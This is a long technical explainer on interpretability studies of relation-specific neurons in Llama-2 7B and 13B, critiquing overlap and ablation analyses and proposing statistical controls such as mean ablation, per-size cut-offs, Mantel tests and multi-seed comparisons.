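In the last row, the heads' contributions from the end of the subject's name identify the relation fairly often, but much less reliably than their contributions from the whole text. The type of subject may therefore explain some of the difference between relations, but not all of it.

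Popovič and Färber also looked for signs that the probes rely on particular words. Only a small fraction of the errors fit this explanation, so they conclude that wording is not the main influence on the probes. This makes it less likely that relation neurons are purely a product of templates. But a probe could also use wording when it gets the answer right, and the result applies to attention heads in varied sentences, not to feed-forward neurons in repeated questions. The probes also show only that relations can be distinguished, and don't measure how many components they share.

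*From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (Zheng and Shi, 2026) tests sharing more directly. It studies a mistake in which a model repeats a word from earlier in the prompt. For example, "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is" makes "Tokyo" a more likely answer than it would otherwise be. Zheng and Shi searched Llama 3.1 8B for the attention heads responsible, separately for each of 19 kinds of relation, and kept 80 heads per search.

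Zheng and Shi then disabled the heads found for one relation and measured how far this corrected the mistake in another, which is called the recovery. A recovery of 1 means the model's preference for the right answer returns to what it was without the distracting sentence. Values can exceed 1 if the preference becomes even stronger. Some relations are easier to correct than others, so they subtracted the average recovery for each target relation.

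| Where the heads came from | Recovery compared with the average for that target |
|---|---|
| The same relation | +0.512 |
| A different relation in the same family | +0.069 |
| A relation in a different family | −0.054 |

The four families are associations, attributes, parts and wholes, and taxonomy. Heads from the same relation work best, so the searches find something specific to each relation. But when the heads come from a different relation, how closely related the two are makes only a small difference.

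Zheng and Shi also found that many of the same heads appeared in many of the searches. Disabling 80 of these common heads gave an average recovery of 1.350, close to the 1.404 for heads found specifically for the target relation. Disabling 80 heads that rarely appeared gave 0.082. A search for one relation can therefore return mostly components that serve many relations, even though the researcher names the whole set after that relation.

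This result doesn't transfer directly to relation neurons. Zheng and Shi chose heads for their effect on the answer, without a contrast set to penalise heads used for several relations. The heads they chose also affect copying from the prompt, whereas Liu and colleagues study facts that the model has to recall from training.

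## If two relations share neurons, does disabling one set harm the other?

Disabling one relation's neurons sometimes harms the other, but the amount of overlap predicts the harm poorly. In Llama-2 7B, company_ceo and company_hq share many neurons, yet the model answers company_hq questions slightly better with the company_ceo neurons disabled. In other cases, disabling the first relation's neurons harms the second but not the reverse, which an overlap matrix can't show.

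### How does the ablation test work?

Liu and colleagues fix the outputs of one relation's 3,000 neurons at zero and ask the model the held-out questions for all twelve relations. These questions cover 50 facts per relation, and an answer is again right if its first two tokens match. After repeating the test with each relation's neurons, they calculate a relative accuracy drop. For questions about relation i and neurons from relation j, it is

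drop(i, j) = (original accuracy on i − accuracy on i without j's neurons) / original accuracy on i

Suppose the intact model answers 40 of 50 company_hq questions correctly, and 30 with the company_ceo neurons disabled. The drop is (0.8 − 0.6)/0.8, or 25%. Because the drop is relative to the starting accuracy, losing ten answers would count as 50% for a relation that started with 20 right answers. A negative drop means accuracy rose.

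The results form a matrix of 144 cells for each model. The twelve cells on the diagonal show how much disabling a relation's neurons harms that relation. The other 132 show the effects on other relations, with two cells for each of the 66 pairs.

Disabling a relation's own neurons clearly lowers accuracy on that relation in most cases, though only moderately for some relations, such as product_company. Accuracy reaches zero only for landmark_country in the 13B model. Disabling 3,000 random neurons makes little difference on average over ten draws. However, relation neurons cluster in the middle layers, and disabling any 3,000 neurons there might do more damage than disabling scattered ones. Random neurons from the same layers and matrices as the relation neurons would be a fairer comparison.

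### Which relations suffer?

The preprint shows the off-diagonal values only in a figure, but its text describes the most striking ones. The table lists these with what the preprint reports about overlap.

| Neurons disabled | Relation tested | Neurons shared | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| person_father | person_mother | 2,053 in 7B | Falls |
| company_ceo | company_hq | "Extensive" in 7B | Rises slightly in both models |
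| person_pro_sport | person_sport_position | Not described | Falls a lot in both models |
| person_sport_position | person_pro_sport | Not described | No large effect in either model |
| star_constellation | landmark_continent | Not described in 7B | Falls in both models |
| landmark_country | landmark_continent | Part of the location group in 13B | Rises in 7B, falls in 13B |

The parent relations are the simplest case. They share many neurons, and disabling one relation's neurons clearly harms the other. The company relations show that a large overlap doesn't always lead to harm, and Liu and colleagues warn against assuming it does.

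In the 13B model, disabling the landmark_country neurons strongly affects several other relations that involve location. These relations also share many neurons with landmark_country in that model, and the 7B model shows neither pattern, so this is the best match between the overlap matrix and the matrix of disabling effects. The preprint doesn't describe comparable damage to landmark_country when the neurons for the other location relations are disabled, although the overlap is the same in both directions.

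Most relations in the 13B model are less affected by the loss of other relations' neurons than in the 7B model. Two exceptions are person_mother and person_occupation, which are sensitive to the loss of several other relations' neurons. The result for person_occupation is puzzling because its accuracy hardly changes as the researchers disable more and more of its own neurons. They suggest that the model has memorised these facts well, but that wouldn't explain why disabling other relations' neurons affects accuracy on them. The search may have missed many of the neurons that person_occupation depends on.

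### Why can harm go one way?

For the two sports relations, Liu and colleagues suggest that the model must work out which sport a person plays before it can name the position. "Midfielder", for example, makes sense only for certain sports. Naming the sport doesn't require knowing the position, so the dependence would go one way.

Because the sets are the same size, the overlap matrix is symmetric and can't show whether disabling one relation's neurons harms the other more than the reverse. If the drops for a pair were 60% in one direction and 0% in the other, a prediction based on overlap would have to be the same for both, and even the best compromise, 30%, would be off by 30 percentage points in each direction.

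One-way harm also implies that the shared neurons are not essential to both relations. Both ablations switch them off, so each ablation would otherwise harm both relations. Either the shared neurons matter only to person_sport_position, or the damage comes from neurons that are only in the person_pro_sport set. The second could easily happen because the ranking tends to leave a neuron out of one relation's set if the neuron responds more strongly to another relation.

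A researcher could distinguish these possibilities by separately disabling the shared neurons, those only in the first set and those only in the second. Each result would need to be compared with the effect of disabling the same number of randomly chosen neurons. The published tests always disable a whole set, so they can't show that the shared neurons cause the harm, even for person_father and person_mother.

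Another possible explanation for one-way harm is that some relations are easier to disrupt than others. Liu and colleagues disabled a relation's own neurons, then compared the facts the model still answered correctly with those it no longer did. Llama-2's training data isn't public, so they estimated how frequent each fact was by counting the documents that mention both its subject and its object in Dolma, an open collection of 3 trillion tokens. The facts the model retained were more frequent for all but three relations in the 7B model and all but two in the 13B. The difference was statistically significant only in the 13B model (p = 0.03, compared with 0.11 in the 7B).

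If facts about playing positions are rarer than facts about sports, they might fail more easily whichever neurons the researcher disables. The researcher could correct for this by subtracting each relation's average drop across all eleven foreign sets, much as Zheng and Shi did for attention heads. A drop well above that average would be better evidence of a specific link between two relations.

### Why does accuracy sometimes rise?

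In the 7B model, accuracy on person_mother rises when neurons for five of the eleven other relations are disabled, though most of those relations are not closely related to it. Liu and colleagues call this neuron interference. They propose that some neurons for one relation interfere with the model's answers about another, and that a smaller model has less capacity to represent relations separately. The abstract of the EMNLP version still includes the claim that disabling neurons can improve recall of other facts.

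The five improvements are weak evidence unless we know how large each one was. If disabling a set changed only a few borderline answers, in either direction, some of the eleven results would be improvements by chance.

The model gets only two tokens for its answer, so a reply that begins "Her mother" counts as wrong even if the right name would have followed. An ablation could therefore also raise or lower accuracy by making such openings less or more common, without changing what the model can recall. Scoring longer answers, or measuring the probability of the correct name, would help separate recall from the form of the reply.

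### How many answers have to change?

Each cell compares the same questions before and after an ablation, so the relevant evidence is how many answers change. If the ablation had no systematic effect, a changed answer would be as likely to go from right to wrong as from wrong to right. If all *n* changed answers go the same way, the two-sided p-value is 2 × (1/2)ⁿ. The table applies this formula to a relation that starts with 40 of 50 answers right. The preprint does not include these calculations.

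| Answers that change, all from right to wrong | p-value | Relative accuracy drop |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.125 | 10% |
| 5 | 0.063 | 12.5% |
| 6 | 0.031 | 15% |
| 12 | 0.00049 | 30% |
| 13 | 0.00024 | 32.5% |

At least six answers must change, all in the same direction, to pass the usual 5% threshold. If answers change in both directions, the net change must be larger. For example, if ten right answers became wrong and four wrong ones became right, the net loss would also be six, but the p-value would be about 0.18.

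Each model has 132 off-diagonal cells, so several could pass the 5% threshold by chance. The simplest correction divides 0.05 by 132, which lowers the threshold to 0.00038. A cell then needs at least 13 one-way changes to pass, or 26 percentage points of accuracy on 50 questions. Some relations have more prompts because they have a second template, but two wordings of the same question aren't independent evidence.

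The strongest effects, such as the damage from disabling the landmark_country neurons in the 13B model, may well pass this stricter test, but the "small accuracy boost" to company_hq probably wouldn't. The boost is more credible because it occurs in both models, but both were tested on the same 50 facts, so a peculiarity of those facts could affect both results.

A list of which answers changed would let readers test every cell. Many of the facts in the search data could also be used in cross-relation tests. For example, the company_hq facts play only a small part, as contrast prompts, in the search for company_ceo neurons. Leaving them out of that search would make them a new and larger test set.

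### What happens with more or fewer neurons?

Liu and colleagues also varied the number of disabled neurons in nine steps from 10 to 50,000. Some relations, such as star_constellation, lose much of their accuracy with only 50 of their neurons disabled, while most fall substantially by 3,000 or 10,000. In the 7B model, average accuracy on the other eleven relations stays stable until about the same point. They cite this to support choosing 3,000, where the damage is still mostly confined to the relation whose neurons are disabled.

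An average over eleven relations can hide a large effect on one of them. If accuracy on one relation fell by 44 percentage points and the rest stayed the same, the average would fall by only four. The preprint therefore also plots each relation separately. For most relations, disabling another relation's neurons has no clear effect until 3,000 to 10,000 are off. The effect is clearest between closely related pairs, such as the two sports relations.

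Larger sets also share more neurons by chance. In the 7B model, two random sets of 3,000 would have about 11 neurons in common, compared with about 120 for sets of 10,000 and almost 3,000 for sets of 50,000. A set of 50,000 contains 6% of all feed-forward neurons, so some damage to other relations would be unsurprising even if the rankings were unrelated. The reported random control covers only sets of 3,000, so it doesn't measure how much damage disabling 50,000 random neurons would do.

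Disabling one relation's 50,000 neurons seldom brings accuracy on the others close to zero. The exception in the 7B model is company_hq, where disabling them reduces accuracy on all twelve relations almost to zero. Liu and colleagues suggest that some of these neurons support general text generation. Which neurons two relations share can therefore matter more than how many they share.

### Do the extra neurons matter by themselves?

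When accuracy falls as the number of disabled neurons rises from 1,000 to 3,000, the cause could be the loss of the extra 2,000 alone or the combined loss of all 3,000. To find out which, Liu and colleagues disabled only the extra 2,000 and retested the 7B model on the held-out questions it had answered correctly with the first 1,000 disabled but not with all 3,000.

Across the twelve relations there were 103 such questions, and the model failed 25 of them without the extra 2,000. Two relations account for 16 of those 25, person_sport_position (11 of 20 questions) and person_mother (5 of 7). On the other ten relations, the model failed 9 of 76. Most of the 103 failures therefore required losing neurons from both groups.

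This fits the researchers' idea of a cumulative effect, but it doesn't show that the extra neurons store additional facts. Suppose the right answer leads its closest rival by 5 points. Disabling the first 1,000 neurons cuts that lead by 4 points, and disabling the next 2,000 cuts it by another 2, which puts the rival ahead.

| Neurons disabled | Remaining lead | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| First 1,000 | 1 | Right |
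| Extra 2,000 only | 3 | Right |
| All 3,000 | −1 | Wrong |

The model gets these questions wrong only when both groups are disabled, even though the extra neurons contribute little. A useful control would be to disable the first 1,000 neurons together with 2,000 random ones. If the model still failed many of the same 103 questions, disabling the first 1,000 might weaken the correct answers so much that any further disturbance makes the model fail.

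In the preprint, Liu and colleagues defined the cumulative effect as the model failing on more facts when more neurons are disabled. In the EMNLP abstract, they replaced that definition with the claim that neurons contribute jointly, which relies less on the idea that different facts depend on different neurons.

### Does it matter which matrices the neurons come from?

The table compares the main test on the 7B model with the side experiments in which Liu and colleagues drew the 3,000 neurons from other sets of matrices. Its pool sizes and percentages follow from the model's dimensions and the published totals.

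| Source of the 3,000 neurons | Neurons available | Share disabled | Effect on the relation itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| All feed-forward matrices | 835,584 | 0.36% | Clear drop for most relations |
| Gate matrices | 352,256 | 0.85% | Similar, but somewhat weaker |
| Up matrices | 352,256 | 0.85% | Little effect on most relations |
| Down matrices | 131,072 | 2.3% | Inconsistent |
| Attention matrices | 524,288 | 0.57% | Inconsistent |
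| Feed-forward and attention matrices | 1,359,872 | 0.22% | Similar to gate matrices |

The number of disabled neurons can't explain these differences, because the down and attention tests disable a larger share of their pools than the main test does.

If relations share attention components, as the researchers suggest, this search would tend to miss them because of its contrast set. The weak effect of disabling the selected attention neurons is little evidence about the components the ranking left out.

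The unit of analysis also matters. Popovič and Färber told relations apart using the vectors that whole attention heads contribute, whereas the ablation test zeroes single outputs of the attention matrices. The information could be spread over many of a head's outputs, none of which ranks especially high or matters much by itself. The tests are therefore better evidence about this way of selecting neurons than about where a model stores facts.

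### Is zero a good replacement value?

Zeroing a neuron removes everything it outputs, including the part that has nothing to do with the relation. Suppose a neuron outputs 10.0 on every company_ceo prompt and 9.9 on every other prompt. Its AP is perfect, but only 0.1 of its output distinguishes the relation. If the rest of the model has adapted to an input of about 10, setting the neuron to zero could disrupt answers about any subject.

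Mean ablation replaces a neuron's output with its average over many prompts, here about 9.9. This removes the distinction between relations but keeps most of the signal. The choice between zeroing and mean ablation could especially affect the off-diagonal cells, because zeroing neurons with large, nearly constant outputs might harm relations that don't use the information about company_ceo.

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, cite an earlier warning that setting a component to zero can push it outside its normal range and break the model, even when the component is unimportant. They consider mean ablation, which uses an average value instead of zero, a reasonable alternative in practice. The choice affected results in the grammar study by Kryvosheieva and colleagues, where the gap between selected and random units was much smaller with averages than with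 zeros. Repeating the Llama-2 tests with average values would show which effects between relations remain.

Ablation can also understate how much a model uses a neuron, because other components may compensate for its loss. Liu and colleagues cite earlier evidence of this self-repair, including a 2023 paper by McGrath and colleagues, who call it the hydra effect. If later layers restore the missing information, disabling a neuron that two relations use may harm neither of them, so a lack of harm does not prove that the relations are independent.

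Disabling sets together could reveal some of these backups. If a model lost two correct answers when either of two sets was disabled alone, but twenty when both were disabled, each set was probably making up for the loss of the other. The margin example gives a similar pattern without any repair, so a researcher would also have to check whether other components become more active after the first ablation.

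### Shared components and shared function

The mismatch between overlap and harm is one case of a more general problem that Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov studied in circuits. Their circuits for GPT-2 small consist of attention heads, feed-forward blocks and the connections between them. To test a circuit, they run it on a normal prompt, such as "Tirana, the capital of", and replace the signals on all other connections with those from a corrupted prompt, such as one about Brasilia. The circuit is faithful if the model still scores "Albania" above "Brazil" by about the same margin as before.

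Let b be the intact model's score on the normal prompts, b′ its score on the corrupted ones, and m the score with only the circuit working normally. Faithfulness is

(m − b′) / (b − b′)

For example, if the intact model scores 4 on the normal prompts and −4 on the corrupted ones, a circuit that scores 2 has a faithfulness of (2 + 4)/(4 + 4) = 0.75.

For each of nine tasks, Hanna and colleagues took the smallest circuit they had found with a faithfulness of at least 0.85 and ran it on the other tasks. They scaled its faithfulness on each of those tasks by how well that task's own circuit performs. Across all pairs, the scaled faithfulness correlated strongly with the two circuits' overlap, measured by the Jaccard index, in both components (0.86) and connections (0.83).

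These correlations come largely from circuits that share almost nothing, which rarely work on each other's tasks, and from nearly identical circuits, which usually do. Moderate overlap was much less informative about whether one circuit would work on another's task.

| Circuits | Overlap of components | Faithfulness on the other task |
|---|---|---|
| Naming a country from its capital, and naming a category ("diamonds, and other" gems) | 0.58 | 0.61 for the category circuit on countries, 0.2 the other way |
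| Continuing a price range, and continuing a rising sequence of numbers | 0.64 | High both ways |

The category circuit is much larger than the others, which probably helps it work on several tasks. The result resembles the one-way harm between the sports relations, but running a circuit alone tests whether its components are enough for a task, while disabling relation neurons tests whether the model needs them. A set could meet either condition without meeting the other. For example, it could be enough for a task but not needed if other components can take over.

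Shared function doesn't require shared neurons either. *Cracking Factual Knowledge* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2025) studies cases where distinct sets of neurons store the same fact while also helping to store different ones. If a model can store one fact in several sets of neurons, it might also use different neurons to carry out the same step for two relations, which an overlap count would miss.

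Sharing components corresponded more closely to sharing function for the attention heads that recurred in Zheng and Shi's searches. But those searches selected heads for their effect on the answer, so heads that responded to a relation without affecting the answer were less likely to be included.

Hanna and colleagues suggest weighting each connection by its importance when comparing circuits, and relation neurons could be weighted the same way. Suppose two relations share 300 neurons, which supply 60% of the total influence on the answer for the first relation but only 10% for the second. Those percentages are the weighted overlaps, whereas the raw overlap is 300 neurons for both relations. A researcher could then disable only those 300 neurons and see whether doing so harms the first relation more.

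## Can two models of different size be compared fairly?

A researcher can compare which pairs of relations share the most neurons in each model, but can't match individual neurons between the models. Attributing a difference to size requires equivalent cut-offs for selecting neurons, the same facts, and several training runs of each size. In the February 2025 preprint, Liu and colleagues select 3,000 neurons from pools of different sizes, use partly different facts for the two models, and have only one training run of each. Any of these could account for some of the difference between the 7B and 13B overlap matrices.

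### Should both models keep 3,000 neurons?

The 13B model has 1.57 times as many feed-forward neurons as the 7B, so a set of 3,000 is 0.23% of its pool instead of 0.36%. To keep the same share as in the 7B model, each set in the 13B would need

3,000 × 1,310,720 / 835,584 ≈ 4,706 neurons

Selecting the same number of neurons from each model is fair if a large model uses about as many neurons for a relation as a small one, but if that number grows in proportion to model size, it is fair to select the same share instead. The preprint doesn't show which is true of the twelve relations. The two pools do have the same mix of neurons, with about 42% from the gate matrices, 42% from the up matrices and 16% from the down matrices.

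An invented example shows how much the choice can matter. In a small model, two relations each have 2,000 neurons of their own, which rank first. Both relations use the next 2,000 neurons, which rank in the same order for each. The remaining neurons are unrelated to either relation. In the large model, every group is exactly 1.5 times as large, so each 2,000 becomes 3,000.

| Neurons kept for each relation | Overlap in the small model | Overlap in the large model |
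|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1,000 (33%) | 0 |
| 4,500 | 2,000 (44%) | 1,500 (33%) |
| 6,000 | 2,000 (33%) | 3,000 (50%) |

With 3,000 neurons per set, the relations seem to share no neurons in the large model. With 6,000, they seem to share more in the large model than in the small one. The overlap is the same in both models, at 33%, only when the sets contain the same proportion of each model's neurons, which is 3,000 in the small model and 4,500 in the large. If the shared neurons ranked first, a cut-off of 3,000 would exaggerate sharing in the large model, with an overlap of 100% compared with 67% in the small one. Using the same cut-off for both models can therefore bias the comparison in either direction, and the overlap alone doesn't show which.

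The remedy is to plot the overlap for each pair of relations against k, the number of neurons kept, alongside the overlap expected by chance. Overlap would be plotted as a share of the set, and k as a share of the pool. This needs no further runs of the model, because every neuron already has an AP from the search. If the location relations overlapped more in the 13B model at every cut-off, the choice of 3,000 couldn't explain the difference. If the two models' curves crossed, which model had more overlap would depend on the cut-off. Liu and colleagues varied k in their ablation tests, but they show the overlap only at 3,000.

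A bias that affected all 66 pairs equally would change the overall level of overlap but not the pairs' ranking. The location group is a change in which pairs stand out, so the cut-off could explain it only if the curves for location relations were shaped differently from the rest. That is possible, since *Rethinking Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models* finds that relations differ in how many relevant neurons they have.

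Another option is to choose k by its effect. For each relation in each model, the researcher could keep the smallest set of neurons whose ablation halves the accuracy on that relation. The sets would then have comparable effects, although they would differ in size. This wouldn't work for every relation, because accuracy on person_occupation and product_company in the 13B model hardly falls however many neurons are ablated.

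### Do both models use the same facts?

Each model's search uses only the prompts that the model answers correctly, so the two searches use partly different facts. For example, if a relation has 400 facts, and the 7B model answers 240 correctly and the 13B model 300, the two searches share between 140 and 240 facts. The other 60 to 160 facts in the 13B search are not used in the 7B search.

The filter also changes the mix of relations in the contrast set, which affects how far a shared neuron's AP falls. Suppose company_hq makes up 12% of the contrast prompts for landmark_country in one model and 5% in the other. A neuron that responds equally to both relations then has an AP for landmark_country of about 0.68 in the first model and 0.83 in the second, so it might reach the top 3,000 only in the second. Differences in the facts the models can recall could therefore cause differences in overlap.

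Even models of the same size can disagree about many questions. In *PolyPythias* (2025), van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues compared small language models that differ only in their seed, the random choices of a training run. They measured agreement on multiple-choice questions with Cohen's kappa, which is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

By the end of training, κ was about 0.5. If chance agreement were 25%, as for random guesses among four options, two runs would give the same answer to 62.5% of the questions. The models have at most 410 million weights, so agreement between the much larger Llama-2 models may well be higher.

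The simplest fix is to use only the facts that both models know, and to give both models the same positive and contrast prompts in each search. If the two matrices became more alike, that would mean the filter caused part of the original difference. Liu and colleagues released their code and data with the EMNLP version, so other researchers could run this test.

Restricting the test to facts that both models know probably favors better-known facts, and a relation with few facts left would give a less reliable neuron set. A second version of the test could use every fact, since calculating AP doesn't require correct answers. Both models would process the same prompts, including some where they fail to recall the object. If the location group appeared in the 13B model but not in the 7B model under both versions, differences in what the models know would be unlikely to explain it.

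### Why does neuron 500 have no counterpart?

The position of a hidden unit within its layer is arbitrary. A gated feed-forward block adds up the contributions of its units, so its output is

SiLU(g₁·x)(u₁·x)d₁ + SiLU(g₂·x)(u₂·x)d₂ + …

where gᵢ, uᵢ and dᵢ are the gate, up and output vectors of unit i. The sum is the same in any order. A researcher could move all three vectors of unit 500 to position 7,000, and those of unit 7,000 to position 500, without changing any answer the model gives.

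Training starts from random weights, so a neuron's position doesn't determine its function. If neuron 500 in layer 15 were in the company_hq set in both the 7B and the 13B model, that would be a coincidence. The models also have different numbers of layers and neurons, so most positions couldn't correspond one to one.

Reordering a model's neurons doesn't change the overlap between two relations, because each shared neuron gets the same new number in both relations' sets. If company_ceo and company_hq share 500 neurons, they still share 500 afterwards. Two models can therefore have the same overlap between relations even though their neurons have no common numbering.

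The sign of an up value is also arbitrary. If a unit's up vector and output vector both change sign, the unit's contribution stays the same. But its up value is now lowest on the prompts where it used to be highest, so its AP can go from the best possible score to the worst. If that up value was in the sets of two relations, it could drop out of both, which would lower the overlap even though the model behaves identically.

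This follows from the formula above, not from a published experiment. Gate values aren't affected, because SiLU treats positive and negative numbers differently. A researcher could remove the ambiguity by scoring every up neuron twice, once with its sign reversed, and keeping the higher AP.

### Why are the outputs of the down matrix less secure?

*SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024) proves that in transformers that use RMSNorm, such as Llama-2, the coordinates that the down matrix adds to the residual stream can change completely without affecting the model's answers.

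RMSNorm rescales each token's vector to a standard length before the next block processes it. In Llama-2, it also multiplies each coordinate by a learned scale.

1. Fold the learned scales into the weights that read the normalised vector, such as the gate and up matrices. The norm then changes only the vector's length.
2. Choose an orthogonal matrix Q, which rotates (or reflects) vectors without changing their length.
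3. Apply Q to everything that enters the residual stream: the initial token vectors and the outputs of all attention and feed-forward blocks.
4. Apply the reverse rotation to every matrix that reads from the stream, including the last one, which turns the final vector into scores for the next token.

Since a rotation doesn't change a vector's length, it makes no difference whether the model rotates before or after normalising:

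RMSNorm(xQ) = RMSNorm(x)Q

Each block then undoes the rotation as it reads the vector, so it computes the same inner values as before. Ashkboos and colleagues compress models by choosing rotations that leave some coordinates with little information, then deleting those coordinates. They removed up to 25% of the weights of Llama-2 70B this way while keeping 99% of its performance on a set of tasks.

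Models that use LayerNorm don't allow this directly. Unlike RMSNorm, LayerNorm subtracts the average of the coordinates. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this singles out one direction, so an arbitrary rotation would change the result. Ashkboos and colleagues first rewrite such models in an equivalent form with RMSNorm.

The rotation changes the outputs of the down matrix but not the gate and up values of any hidden unit, because the gate and up vectors rotate with the input. The example below rotates the two output coordinates of an invented model by 45 degrees.

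| Prompt | Coordinate 1 | Coordinate 2 | Coordinate 1, rotated | Coordinate 2, rotated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First company_ceo prompt | 1 | 5 | 4.24 | 2.83 |
| Second company_ceo prompt | 1 | −5 | −2.83 | −4.24 |
| First contrast prompt | 0 | 5 | 3.54 | 3.54 |
| Second contrast prompt | 0 | −5 | −3.54 | −3.54 |

Before the rotation, coordinate 1 is higher on both company_ceo prompts than on either contrast prompt, so its AP is 1. After the rotation, the two coordinates have APs of 0.83 and 0.50. The rotation removes no information about company_ceo, but neither coordinate alone now separates the company_ceo prompts perfectly from the contrast prompts.

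If the down neurons entered the relation sets in proportion to their share of the pool, they would make up about 470 of every 3,000. The number of down neurons that two relations share depends partly on axes that the model's behaviour doesn't determine. Those axes may still have some meaning in a trained model, because the learned scales act on individual coordinates. But comparing models is safer without the down neurons, and little would be lost by leaving them out, since ablating them alone had no consistent effect on the relation they came from.

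### A test for comparing two matrices

The simplest statistic for comparing the matrices is the correlation between the two models' rankings of the 66 pairs. A rank correlation of 1 means the pairs have the same order in both models, and 0 means the orders are unrelated. Using ranks also keeps one extreme value, such as the overlap between the two parent relations in the 7B model, from dominating the result.

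The usual p-value for a rank correlation would be misleading, because the 66 overlaps aren't independent. Each relation appears in 11 pairs, so if the search goes badly for one relation, as may have happened for person_mother in the 13B model, all 11 of its overlaps can change together.

The Mantel test deals with this by shuffling whole relations instead of single cells. The researcher keeps one matrix fixed and randomly reassigns the twelve relation names in the other, moving each row together with its column. Repeating this perhaps 10,000 times shows the range of correlations to expect if the two patterns were unrelated. The p-value is the share of labellings, including the original, that give a correlation at least as high as the original's.

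An example with invented overlaps for four relations is small enough to check completely.

| Pair | Small model | Rank | Large model | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| country_capital and country_currency | 900 | 1 | 700 | 2 |
| song_composer and book_author | 600 | 2 | 800 | 1 |
| country_capital and song_composer | 150 | 3 | 200 | 3 |
| country_capital and book_author | 120 | 4 | 100 | 5 |
| country_currency and book_author | 90 | 5 | 110 | 4 |
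| country_currency and song_composer | 60 | 6 | 50 | 6 |

Four of the six ranks differ by one, so the squared differences add up to 4. The rank correlation is 1 − (6 × 4)/(6 × 35), or 0.89. The four relation names can be ordered in 24 ways, and only the true order gives a correlation this high, so p = 1/24, or 0.042. Shuffling the six cells freely would give p = 0.017, which overstates the evidence. With twelve relations there are about 479 million orders, so the test can detect much weaker similarities.

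A low p-value would show that the two models' patterns have something in common, but not that they are the same, and a high p-value would not prove that they are unrelated. The correlation itself is more informative, but even two matrices for the same model wouldn't correlate perfectly if they came from separate halves of the facts. A correlation of 0.6 between the 7B and 13B models would be stronger evidence that their patterns differ if each model's two halves correlated at 0.95 than if they correlated at 0.65.

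Relabelling can also test the location group by itself. For each of the 66 pairs, the researcher would subtract the rank in one model from the rank in the other, then average the change over the six pairs of location relations. The researcher would compute the same average for each of the 495 ways to choose four relations out of twelve. If the true location group moved up more than any other group, the p-value would be 1/495, or about 0.002.

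That figure would be too optimistic here because Liu and colleagues noticed the group by looking at the 13B matrix. One of the 495 possible groups always changes the most, and a reader can often find something its members have in common. The category is flexible enough to include star_constellation, though few people would have listed constellations as locations beforehand. A stronger test would use new relations about places, chosen before anyone has seen their overlaps.

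### Could the difference come from the seed?

Llama-2 7B and 13B differ in size, but they also come from separate training runs with different starting weights. Liu and colleagues attribute the differences in how neurons function to both size and starting weights, and they list the order of the training data and other settings as further possible causes. With one run of each size, no analysis of the two models can separate the effect of size from the other causes.

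Suppose the average overlap among the four location relations varies between training runs of the same size, with a standard deviation of 200 neurons. The difference between any two runs would then have a standard deviation of 283 neurons, even if size had no effect. No one appears to have measured how much the overlap between relation neurons actually varies from run to run.

Disabling the landmark_country neurons in the 13B model also harms its performance on other location relations, which makes it more likely that the location group is real in that model. But this ablation test uses the same training run as the overlap measurement, so another 13B run might show neither the overlap nor the harm.

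The best-known evidence about how much individual neurons depend on the random seed comes from GPT2-medium, an older and much smaller model. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared five versions of the model that have the same design and training data but different seeds. They recorded the activation of every neuron on 100 million tokens. For each neuron in the first version, they found the most strongly correlated neuron in each of the other four, then averaged the four correlations.

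Almost any large collection of units would produce some correlation, so they replaced the units in each layer of the other models with random mixtures of those units, repeated the search, and subtracted this baseline from the original correlation. A unit with an average correlation of 0.75 and a baseline of 0.20, for example, would have an excess of 0.55. They called a unit universal if its excess was above 0.5, although they say no threshold is correct in principle.

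| Model | Units that recur across five runs |
|---|---|
| GPT2-medium | 1.23% |
| Pythia-160M | 1.26% |
| GPT2-small | 4.16% |

For GPT2-medium, the paper also gives a count of 1,253 out of 98,304 units, or 1.27%. Whichever figure is right, almost all units lack a close match in the other runs. The few that recur tend to have clear meanings. Some respond to a single letter, others to a comma just before the current word, and a few to places in a particular region, such as Canada, Japan or Latin America. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) adds that universal neurons appear early in training, that over 80% of them remain universal at later stages, and that disabling them makes the model's predictions significantly worse.

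These results make it plausible that an overlap matrix would change with the seed, but they don't show by how much. Two runs could use completely different units for company_hq and landmark_country and still have the same number of units shared by the two relations. But Gurnee and colleagues cite earlier work in which networks learned the same low-dimensional subspaces, but not with the same individual neurons. If a model spreads information about two relations over its units differently in each run, the number of units that rank high for both could differ, even though the relations are equally similar in every run.

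### What would several runs of each size show?

With several runs of each size, a researcher could make an overlap matrix for each run and calculate the rank correlation between each pair of matrices. The researcher could then test whether matrices from different sizes correlate less than matrices from the same size. The invented results below have the same correlation between sizes but lead to different conclusions.

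| Average rank correlation | Result A | Result B |
|---|---|---|
| Between runs of the small model | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| Between runs of the large model | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| Between a small and a large run | 0.45 | 0.45 |

In result A, size changes which relations overlap. In result B, two runs of the same size differ as much as two runs of different sizes, so the seed (or noise in the search) is enough to explain the difference. A researcher with one run of each size would have only a single value of about 0.45, which fits both results.

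The researcher can test the gap in result A by shuffling the size labels among the runs. Two runs of each size aren't enough, because four runs can be split into two pairs in only three ways, so the lowest possible p-value is 1/3. With three runs of each size, the minimum is 1/10. At least four of each are needed to get below the usual 5% threshold, with a minimum of 1/35, or about 0.029.

Suitable models exist, but only at small sizes. Van der Wal and colleagues extended Pythia, a family of open models, to ten runs at each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million weights. All fifty runs use the same text, and runs of the same size use the same training settings. The seed changes both the starting weights and how the text is grouped into batches, so researchers can use these runs to separate the effect of size from the effect of the seed, but not the effect of starting weights from that of batching.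 The team released 154 saved versions of each run, so a researcher could also check when in training an overlap pattern appears.

The suite also shows the risk of relying on one run. Accuracy was generally consistent across seeds, but two of the ten runs at 410 million weights were outliers, and both had sudden spikes in their training loss. A researcher who had only one of those two runs might have attributed its unusual results to the model's size.

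Small models answer fewer factual questions correctly, so a study with this suite would need to use relations that even the smaller models can answer questions about, or drop the correct-answer filter from the search. Its results also might not apply to models with billions of weights. The nearest equivalent for Llama-2 is a set of ten models with the 7B design that Madaan and colleagues trained from different starting weights in 2024. Van der Wal and colleagues reported in 2025 that these models were not publicly available.

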